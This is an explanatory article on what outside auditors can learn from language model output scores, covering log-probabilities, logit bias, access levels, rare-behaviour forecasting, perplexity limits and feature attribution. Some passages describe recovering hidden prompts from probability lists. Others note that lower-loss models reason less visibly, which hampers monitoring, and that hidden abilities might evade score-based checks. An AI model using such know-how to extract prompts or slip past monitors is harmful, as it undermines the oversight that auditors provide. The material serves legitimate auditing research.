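# What external auditors can learn from a model's output scores alone

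## What are output scores, and how do they differ from access to the weights?

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a number, called an output score, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software then picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers this way. Most users never see the scores, because the company that runs the model computes them on its own machines and sends back only the words.

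External auditors are people outside the company who test a model for problems such as dangerous abilities or dishonesty. What they can find depends on their access to the model. Many use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and may return text alone or text with scores. A few auditors get the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine everything the model computes. Scores reveal more than text alone but less than the weights. They are the last thing a model computes before it produces a word, so they contain more information than the word itself, but they don't show the earlier steps of the calculation.

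### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens available to it. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that vocabularies run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Llama 2, the Meta model used in the paper's experiments, has 32,000.

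The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which uses some of the weights to update them. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the output matrix, the last block of weights, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a raw number called a logit.

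A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that everything is positive and adds up to 1. For a token i with logit zᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. An auditor who sees only the probabilities can therefore work out the differences between the logits, but not the logits themselves.

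APIs that return scores usually return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. In the example these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are 1 apart, as the logits were. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, illustrates this with a request to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The answer "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, or probabilities of about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. An auditor who saw only the word "Neutral" could not tell whether its probability was 98% or 51%. The scores show how probability is split between the labels but not which words in the sentence produced that split, so Dong, who works at Google, is too generous in presenting the feature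 as a view into the model's reasoning.

After softmax, the software randomly draws one token according to the probabilities. Two settings affect which token it draws. The software divides the logits by the first, temperature, before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities in the three-token example become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The second, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a set total. The text an auditor reads may therefore not be a fair sample of what the model computed. For example, if the provider sets top-p at 0.99, a token that falls entirely within the least likely 1% of the probability never appears, however many times the auditor repeats the prompt.

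### The forms score access takes

The most limited form of score access gives only the log-probability of each token in the reply. This shows how likely the reply was, but not what the alternatives were. A common, broader form also lists the most likely candidates at each position, often as many as 20. The broadest form gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which for Llama 2 means 32,000 numbers for each token of output.

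Morris and colleagues found that the improbable tokens in that full list carry information about earlier text. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap at increasing distances from it. A measure that mainly weights the most likely tokens can fall to zero as the distance grows, but a bit-by-bit comparison of the two lists kept showing differences. The remaining differences were among the improbable tokens, which a top-20 list omits.

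They then trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the full list of probabilities at a single position. On the chat version of Llama 2, it recovered 23% of prompts exactly. A comparison model that used the chat model's written output got many of the words right but recovered no prompts exactly, so the probabilities held a good deal of information that the text did not. The prompts were short, at most 64 tokens, and exact recovery fell to between 7% and 8% on two narrower collections that differed from the training mix.

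Scoring a text that the auditor supplies is a different service, in which the model generates nothing. The auditor submits a passage, such as a page of a novel, and gets back the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The log-probability of the whole passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the passage has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.61, an average of −1.54 per token. Researchers often convert this average to perplexity by flipping its sign and taking the exponential. The perplexity here is about 4.6, which means the model predicts the passage about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 4.6 options for each token.

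Chat APIs mostly return scores for what the model writes, not for what the user sends. An auditor can still score a supplied text indirectly by sending its opening, looking up the next token in the list of likely candidates, adding that token to the opening, and repeating. Dong uses the same loop to build an auto-complete tool. It is a poor way to score passages because a thousand-token passage takes about a thousand requests, and the loop breaks wherever the text's next token is missing from the list. A chat model may also treat the opening as a message to answer, in which case the scores don't measure how likely the text is as a continuation.

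### Logit bias

Some APIs let a user add a number to a token's logit before softmax. Developers use this logit bias to suppress or encourage a word. Auditors can also use it for measurement, because its effect on the token's probability follows an exact rule.

Let z be the token's logit, p its probability, and R the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Then p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + R), and the odds of the token, p / (1 − p), equal exp(z) / R. A bias of b multiplies exp(z) by exp(b) and leaves R alone, so it multiplies the odds by exp(b). In logarithms, with p′ for the new probability:

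log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = log[p / (1 − p)] + b

The bias moves the token's log-odds by exactly b, whatever the rest of the vocabulary looks like. Suppose a bias of 10 brings a token to a probability of 0.5. Its odds are now 1 and its log-odds 0, so its log-odds before the bias were −10, and its original probability was 1 / (1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.000045. An auditor who could only read text would have to draw some 22,000 replies to expect to see that token once. (The rule as written assumes a temperature of 1. At temperature T, a bias that enters before the division moves the log-odds by b/T.)

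An auditor can recover a model's scores from an API that returns only text, provided it allows logit bias. Morris and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the API always returns the most likely token, and search for the smallest bias that makes another token the output. That bias is the gap between the two tokens' logits. In the three-token example, it is 2 for the least likely token. Each request halves the remaining range, so covering the whole vocabulary takes one request per token for each bit of precision, or 512,000 requests for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits. This is slow and expensive but feasible. An auditor can also use full lists of scores to learn about a model's size.

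### The ladder from text to weights

Text, scores, hidden states and weights are increasing levels of access, and an auditor with one level can compute the levels below it. With the weights, an auditor can run the model on any input and read every hidden state and logit. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a given weight or part of the input changed slightly, and can fine-tune the model by training it further on new data. An auditor with less access can only infer what the higher levels contain, for example by sampling text repeatedly to estimate scores, or by using scores to guess what happened in the layers that produced them.

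The ladder ranks access by the kind of output an auditor sees, largely regardless of which version of the model produced it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies several generous arrangements as text-only access, including a version without training to refuse harmful requests, the model's unedited reasoning, and the option to switch off safety filters. For an auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon, text from the version that does not refuse may well be more useful than scores from the public one.

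Even full access to a model's weights does not give an auditor the training data or company documents, such as the results of the developer's internal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. Access to the model alone provides none of this.

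Authors usually name levels of model access by colour, but they divide them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for access to data and documents. Charnock and colleagues use the same three colours but place one of the boundaries differently.

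| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written replies only | black-box | black-box |
| Log-probabilities or logits | grey-box | grey-box |
| A view of some hidden states | grey-box | grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | white-box | grey-box |
| Full access to hidden states and gradients | white-box | white-box |
| Training data, documents, internal test results | outside-the-box | a separate scale, "model information" |

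Both papers class output scores as grey-box access, but they use that term for a wide range of access. A "grey-box audit" could rest on twenty scores per token or on an inspection of the model's internal layers, and under Charnock and colleagues' definition it could include retraining the model. At the end of this range closest to white-box, Casper and colleagues add "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any computation on the model but not copy it. Other writers use the terms even more loosely and call anything that comes through an API black-box, including scores. These labels are therefore a poor guide to what the auditors saw, and Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing its access and methods. "Text-only access", "score access" and "weight access" are clearer labels.

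### What public APIs return in late 2026

Commercial APIs once routinely offered output scores. These scores are now mostly unavailable for the strongest closed models, in large part because of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

OpenAI's case is the best documented. The reference for its Responses API still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, and a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, posted a working request for the top 20 from the small model GPT-4.1 nano. But in the 25 November 2026 version of *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove every log-probability setting from a request unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They cannot do so in GPT-6.1 Sol or in GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide, so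 these two return no scores. The same instruction applies to temperature and top-p, so an auditor cannot control the sampling either.

Where the option exists, it has not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, developers tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Requesting two or more top candidates worked on GPT-5.1 but caused a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. A later test got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An auditor relying on the documentation should therefore try the request first. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user also reported that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted a logit bias but refused log-probabilities, the combination that the search by Morris and colleagues needs.

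When an auditor switches reasoning off to get scores, the scores describe a model that answers straight away. The public mostly uses a model that reasons first, and the two can behave differently. Even if a provider returned scores with reasoning on, the scores on the final answer would only give its probability after one particular chain of steps. The answer's overall probability is an average over all the chains the model might have written, so the auditor would still need sampling to estimate it.

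The evidence for Anthropic comes from its compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's API send requests to Claude. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log-probabilities and logit bias as "ignored", and the field where scores would appear as always empty. Users who make these requests get no error message. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the layer also rejects any temperature below 1 and any top-p other than 0.99. An auditor using the layer with these models can therefore estimate a probability only by repeated sampling, and cannot measure the tail of the distribution.

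A reasoning model can technically return scores. Google introduced them on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can reason before answering. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, in the version of 25 October 2026, still describes the option, which returns the log-probability of each chosen token, plus 1 to 20 top candidates. It does not list the models that support it, and users have found that newer ones do not. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned scores until that day and then began to reject the request. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, a reply on Google's forum called it intended behaviour for all 3.X models. Google's newer Interactions API has no setting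 for scores, as LossFunctionary noticed while moving software to it and reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

Companies that host other developers' models set their own terms. Oracle's *Namespace Logprobs* describes an option that returns the top candidates at each position plus the sampled token. The list can be one entry longer than the user requested because the sampler sometimes picks a token outside the top candidates. A host's limits matter much less for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. An auditor with enough hardware can run such a model directly, including its reasoning, and compute the full list of logits for any text.

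## How well can scores measure what a model does and how capable it is?

Scores save an auditor the most work when the question is about one exact reply. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with a particular dangerous sentence once in every 10,000 tries. An auditor with text-only access has to send the prompt over and over until the sentence turns up. If p is its probability, the chance that it stays absent from n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

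n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

replies, or about 30,000. Those replies would contain the sentence three times on average, which is too few to tell a rate of 1 in 5,000 from a rate of 1 in 20,000. Pinning the rate down to within about 10% takes around 100 sightings, and so a million replies.

An auditor who can score a supplied text needs only one pass through the model to find the probability that it produces that text, however rare the text is. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, its log-probability is 20 × (−0.69), or about −13.9, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in a million. An API that lists only the 20 most likely tokens at each position is a weak substitute, since replies are often rare because they contain a token too improbable to be listed.

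### From one string to a behaviour

The 20-token example also shows the problem with scoring single strings. The model had only about two likely continuations at each position, yet the probability of the exact sentence was one in a million. A model that explained how to make a poison every time someone asked could word the explanation differently each time. An auditor who scored one wording would then get a tiny probability for something the model always does.

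What auditors usually care about is a behaviour, which is a set of strings. Its probability for a prompt x is the sum over every reply y in the set B:

P(B | x) = Σ p(y | x), for all y in B

Nobody can compute this sum directly. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, and an auditor would have to decide whether each one counts as the behaviour. Adding up the probabilities of the strings an auditor can think of gives a lower bound on the true probability, which can show that a model produces the behaviour but can't rule the behaviour out.

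An auditor can do better with importance sampling, a standard statistical method. The auditor draws replies from an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour more often, such as the same model with an instruction that encourages it, and then uses scores to correct for the alteration. Each reply that shows the behaviour gets a weight of p(y) / q(y), its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the altered one. Say 500 of 1,000 altered replies show the behaviour and their weights average 0.0002. The estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, the auditor would need about 30,000 replies to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour even once. Importance sampling misses any form of the behaviour that the altered version never produces, and a handful of replies with very large weights can dominate the result.

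### Behaviour that is rare across prompts

Other failures are rare because very few prompts trigger them. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a test with a few thousand prompts will probably not include one that triggers the failure, but a product that receives a billion requests will fail about a thousand times.

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers that always pick the most likely token. For eight defined distributions of random inputs, they chose target tokens that the models output for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates by running more than four billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear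 even once.

One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token and corrects for the search by importance sampling. The other runs ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's scores or final hidden states, and extrapolates to the rare event. The simplest version records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit and estimates how often that gap would close. Both groups gave better estimates than plain counting, and searching did better than extrapolation. But an auditor who sees only logits can use the simple extrapolation and not Wu and Hilton's searches, which use gradients and therefore need the weights. Their models were very small even for 2024, though, and the ranking may not hold in large ones.

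Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-size models and asked a more practical question: after a test with a few thousand prompts, how likely is the worst prompt among millions to produce a given behaviour? They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour, called its elicitation probability, and use only the largest values. When −ln(−ln p) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, these values lie close to a straight line, which is extended to give the forecast.

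Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000, and the line implies that the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts then has a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. For 100,000 prompts it is 14%, and for a million it is 37%. The forecast would be that the behaviour becomes common for some users, even though it might never have occurred in the test. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test.

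The method depends on measuring small probabilities for many prompts. Scores help when the behaviour is one exact string, because the auditor then needs only one scored pass per prompt. For a broader behaviour, the auditor has to draw many replies to each prompt. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so I would not read a reassuring forecast as a limit on what they could get the model to do.

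### First tokens and written answers

Many evaluations use multiple-choice questions to avoid summing over strings. The auditor compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. A single request then gives both the answer and a measure of how strongly the model favours it.

The shortcut assumes that the reply would begin with a letter, but chat models often begin with "Sure" or "I" instead. If such openings take 98% of the probability, the four letters share the remaining 2%, and their order may not match the answer the model gives two sentences later. The model may also go on to refuse. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *"My Answer is C"*, compared first-token answers with written answers and found mismatch rates of over 60% in the worst cases. The mismatch was worst in models trained heavily on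 conversation or safety. Telling the model to start with a letter, or giving it a template to follow, did not remove the mismatch.

Those were open-weight chat models from around 2023, and the 60% figure is a poor guide to any particular model in use now, because the rate depends on how a model tends to open its replies. But the cause remains, and Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) still treat it as a current problem in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. Their partial fix is to write the start of the model's reply, with words such as "The correct option is:", and read the scores after that. This substantially improved accuracy and consistency across a range of models, but it only works where the auditor can begin the model's reply.

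An auditor can easily check for the problem by adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers. In Dong's restaurant example, the three labels add up to about 99%, which leaves little probability for other openings. A total of 2% would suggest that the auditor should read the written replies. The test doesn't work on a reasoning model that writes its steps first, because the first token is part of the reasoning.

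### Models that reason before they answer

For a reasoning model, the overall probability of an answer a to a prompt x is a sum over every possible reasoning text r:

P(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r), for all r

The score from one run gives p(a | x, r) for a single reasoning text r. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after 70% of its reasoning texts and 0.01 after the other 30%. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. An auditor who reads the score from one run will see either 99% or 1%, both far from the overall probability.

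Averaging the scores over many runs gives the right number, but it is only slightly more precise than counting the answers. A count varies because the model writes different reasoning each time and because the final answer is drawn at random once the reasoning is done. Using scores removes only the variation from that final draw. This is about 5% of the variance in the example, so 95 runs with scores are roughly as precise as 100 runs without. The more strongly the reasoning determines the answer, the less precision the scores add.

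How many runs an auditor needs to detect a rare answer depends on why the answer is rare. If every reasoning text leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of the dangerous answer, the auditor can measure that chance by scoring the answer in one run. If one reasoning text in 10,000 leads to the answer with near certainty, almost every run gives the answer a probability close to zero, and the auditor needs the same 30,000 runs as someone who sees only text. Scoring a complete string of reasoning plus answer gives a lower bound on the answer's probability, but the bound is too low to be useful, since a 1,000-token text with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰.

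### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Auditors and developers also use scores to ask how capable a model is in general. The usual measure is the logarithm of perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to N

Developers mostly call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it on a base model, which is the product of pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

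Predicting text well requires more than learning word order. To give a high probability to the next line of a computer program, for example, a model has to keep track of what the earlier code does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well this measure still tracks perceived performance.

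A model's log-probability for the right answer can improve even as it starts getting the question wrong. Suppose a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.2, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.25. The wrong answer is now the more probable of the two. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for compact transformers, the design behind most language models. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong and that still has very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show how often such sequences occur in practice, so it is more a reason to test accuracy separately than a reason to stop using perplexity.

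Comparing two models is harder still, because log-perplexity divides by the number of tokens, and different models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total log-probability, −1,000. If one tokeniser splits it into 500 tokens and the other into 700, the log-perplexities are 2.0 and 1.43, although both models predicted the passage equally well. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raises this problem about Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and so look better per token. Dividing by characters or bytes instead of tokens solves the problem.

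No formula can correct for differences between test texts. Code is more predictable than conversation, and a model looks better than it is when tested on text it memorised in training. Two models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same text and neither model was trained on it.

### The 2026 dispute over perplexity limits

These technicalities became a policy question on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for making perplexity a shared metric between developers. It proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

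The figures come from a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, lists a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. From GPT-4o to the unreleased model, perplexity falls from 2.47 to 2.08, roughly the difference between choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens and choosing among two.

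Most of the fall in log-perplexity is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two joined straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If that pace held, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for this speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

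The bend's meaning is also unclear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI changed its tokeniser in between, and the published curve may not correct for this. The held-out set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of improvements in one model around March 2026, which would explain the bend without a new era of faster research. Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss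 had kept falling before then.

Capability tests show no matching bend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one number, did not speed up in early 2026, and neither did METR's own index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models and in the middle of the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long output. Improving at this would raise benchmark results while leaving the base model's loss almost unchanged. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a lightly reviewed note, but it fits the timing of both accelerations.

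Anthropic's chief science officer had replied the day before in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, using figures from the report by 机器之心.

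| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let the more capable o3 through. The OpenAI and Claude losses can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

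Perplexity tracks capability better in Anthropic's figures for 2026 than in Kaplan's chosen pairs. The report lists loss and index for seven recent Claude models, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, index 169.9) to an unreleased model from November (0.225 and 186.3). In every pair of these models except one, the model with the lower loss has the higher index. Training after the base model presumably also improved over the same months, so lower loss can't explain all of the rise in the index. Still, loss seems to rank a company's successive models well while their later training stays similar, and to fail when that training changes a lot, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

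Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. They could do this, for example, by changing how training winds down or by adding a second training objective. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. But letting loss fall also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

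Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave unaffected, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity in a way that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the Epoch index from log-perplexity and release date. At fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The progress that perplexity doesn't capture was therefore 52% of the overall rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

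The formula explains 90% of the variation, and the result hardly changed between code, web text and other material, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI's use of code had skewed its curve. But the sample is only 19 models, from a period without any limit. Under a real limit, companies would move people and computing power into later training, and progress at fixed perplexity could be faster than in Ivanov's data. Ivanov therefore concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and is unsure whether even this applies to closed models.

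### Could an outsider check the figures?

Ivanov's estimate is the only one in this dispute that an outsider can repeat from start to finish, because the models are open and the measuring code is public. An auditor with API access can't do the same for OpenAI or Anthropic. Their APIs serve the finished assistant, not the base model, and the strongest models return no scores. OpenAI also computed its published number on its own private code, so even an auditor with the base model's weights could not reproduce it.

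The measurement would be easy to arrange. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. A company could run its base model on these texts and return one total log-probability per document, which the third party would divide by the document's length in bytes. The company would not need to share twenty candidates per token or full lists of logits, so it would reveal very little about its model. Using new texts and keeping them secret until the test would rule out memorisation.

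Scores are hard to trust as a measure of a model's capability. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones that scores alone would not expose. To find them, auditors would have to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Even then, some cases would remain arguable, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons.

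Evaluators with that kind of access may not be able to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Pachocki similarly hesitated over OpenAI's perplexity figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

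## Can scores show which parts of an input produced an answer?

An auditor who knows how likely an answer is may next want to know what in the prompt made it likely. If a model advises against a loan, was it the applicant's income, postcode or name that tipped the decision? Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for an output. The simplest method removes one part, runs the model again and records how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

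drop for part i = ln p(answer | full prompt) − ln p(answer | prompt without part i)

Suppose a prompt contains several passages about a bridge and asks when it opened. The model answers "1932" with a log-probability of −0.1, which is a probability of about 90%. If removing one passage lowers the log-probability to −3.1, a drop of 3, the answer has become e³, or about 20, times less likely. Researchers call this test leave-one-out. It takes one run with the full prompt and one with each part removed, so testing every sentence in a 98-sentence prompt takes 99 runs.

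The auditor has to score the original answer after every change to the prompt, even when the model would now write something else. Most chat APIs don't score text the user supplies, so the test is easy on them only when the answer is a single token that appears in the list of top candidates. An auditor who sees only the model's text can easily miss a fall in the answer's probability from 90% to 60%. In a reasoning model, removing a passage also changes the reasoning, so the auditor has to average each drop over many runs.

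### Two passages that each suffice

Leave-one-out can fail when the prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose passages A and B both give the bridge's opening date. The log-probability of "1932" is −6 with neither passage and −0.1 with either one or both. Removing only one passage changes nothing, because the other still gives the date. Both passages therefore get a score of zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

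Shapley values, which game theorists developed for dividing a payoff among players, handle this case better. Imagine adding the passages one at a time and crediting each with the rise it causes when its turn comes. A passage's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If A comes first, it gets 5.9 and B gets 0, and if B comes first, the credits are reversed. Each passage therefore has a Shapley value of 2.95. For n parts, with v(S) as the log-probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the parts in S, the value of part i is

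φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], for all sets S that leave out i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. It showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, only one has a certain set of desirable properties.

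The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n parts. Ten passages need 1,024 runs, twenty need about a million, and 98 sentences need about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which uses Shapley values for documents that a search system retrieved, says the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. With more parts, auditors have to estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

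Shapley values also hide something that leave-one-out shows. The table gives log-probabilities for three ways an answer could depend on A and B.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Drop when A is removed | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | −6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 2.95 |
| Each adds some support | −6 | −3.05 | −3.05 | −0.1 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
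| The answer needs both | −6 | −6 | −6 | −0.1 | 5.9 | 2.95 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so an auditor can't use them to work out the effect of deleting passage A. With only two passages, the auditor can instead look at all four scores, which contain everything in the table.

Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for second copies of the facts needed to answer questions about long reports, papers and slide decks. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy outside the listed source. They then took questions that four models had answered correctly with a copy in the prompt, and masked first the listed source and then every copy. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was masked but not when every copy was. A test that masks only the listed source would wrongly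 suggest that these answers did not depend on the fact. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Masking every copy can show that an answer depends on the fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, no combination of masks can show which copy the model read.

### Fitting a simple model to random removals

Another approach removes many random combinations of parts and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The best-known early version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain a prediction about a text x, LIME creates altered versions z by deleting random words and records the model's probability f(z) for each. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

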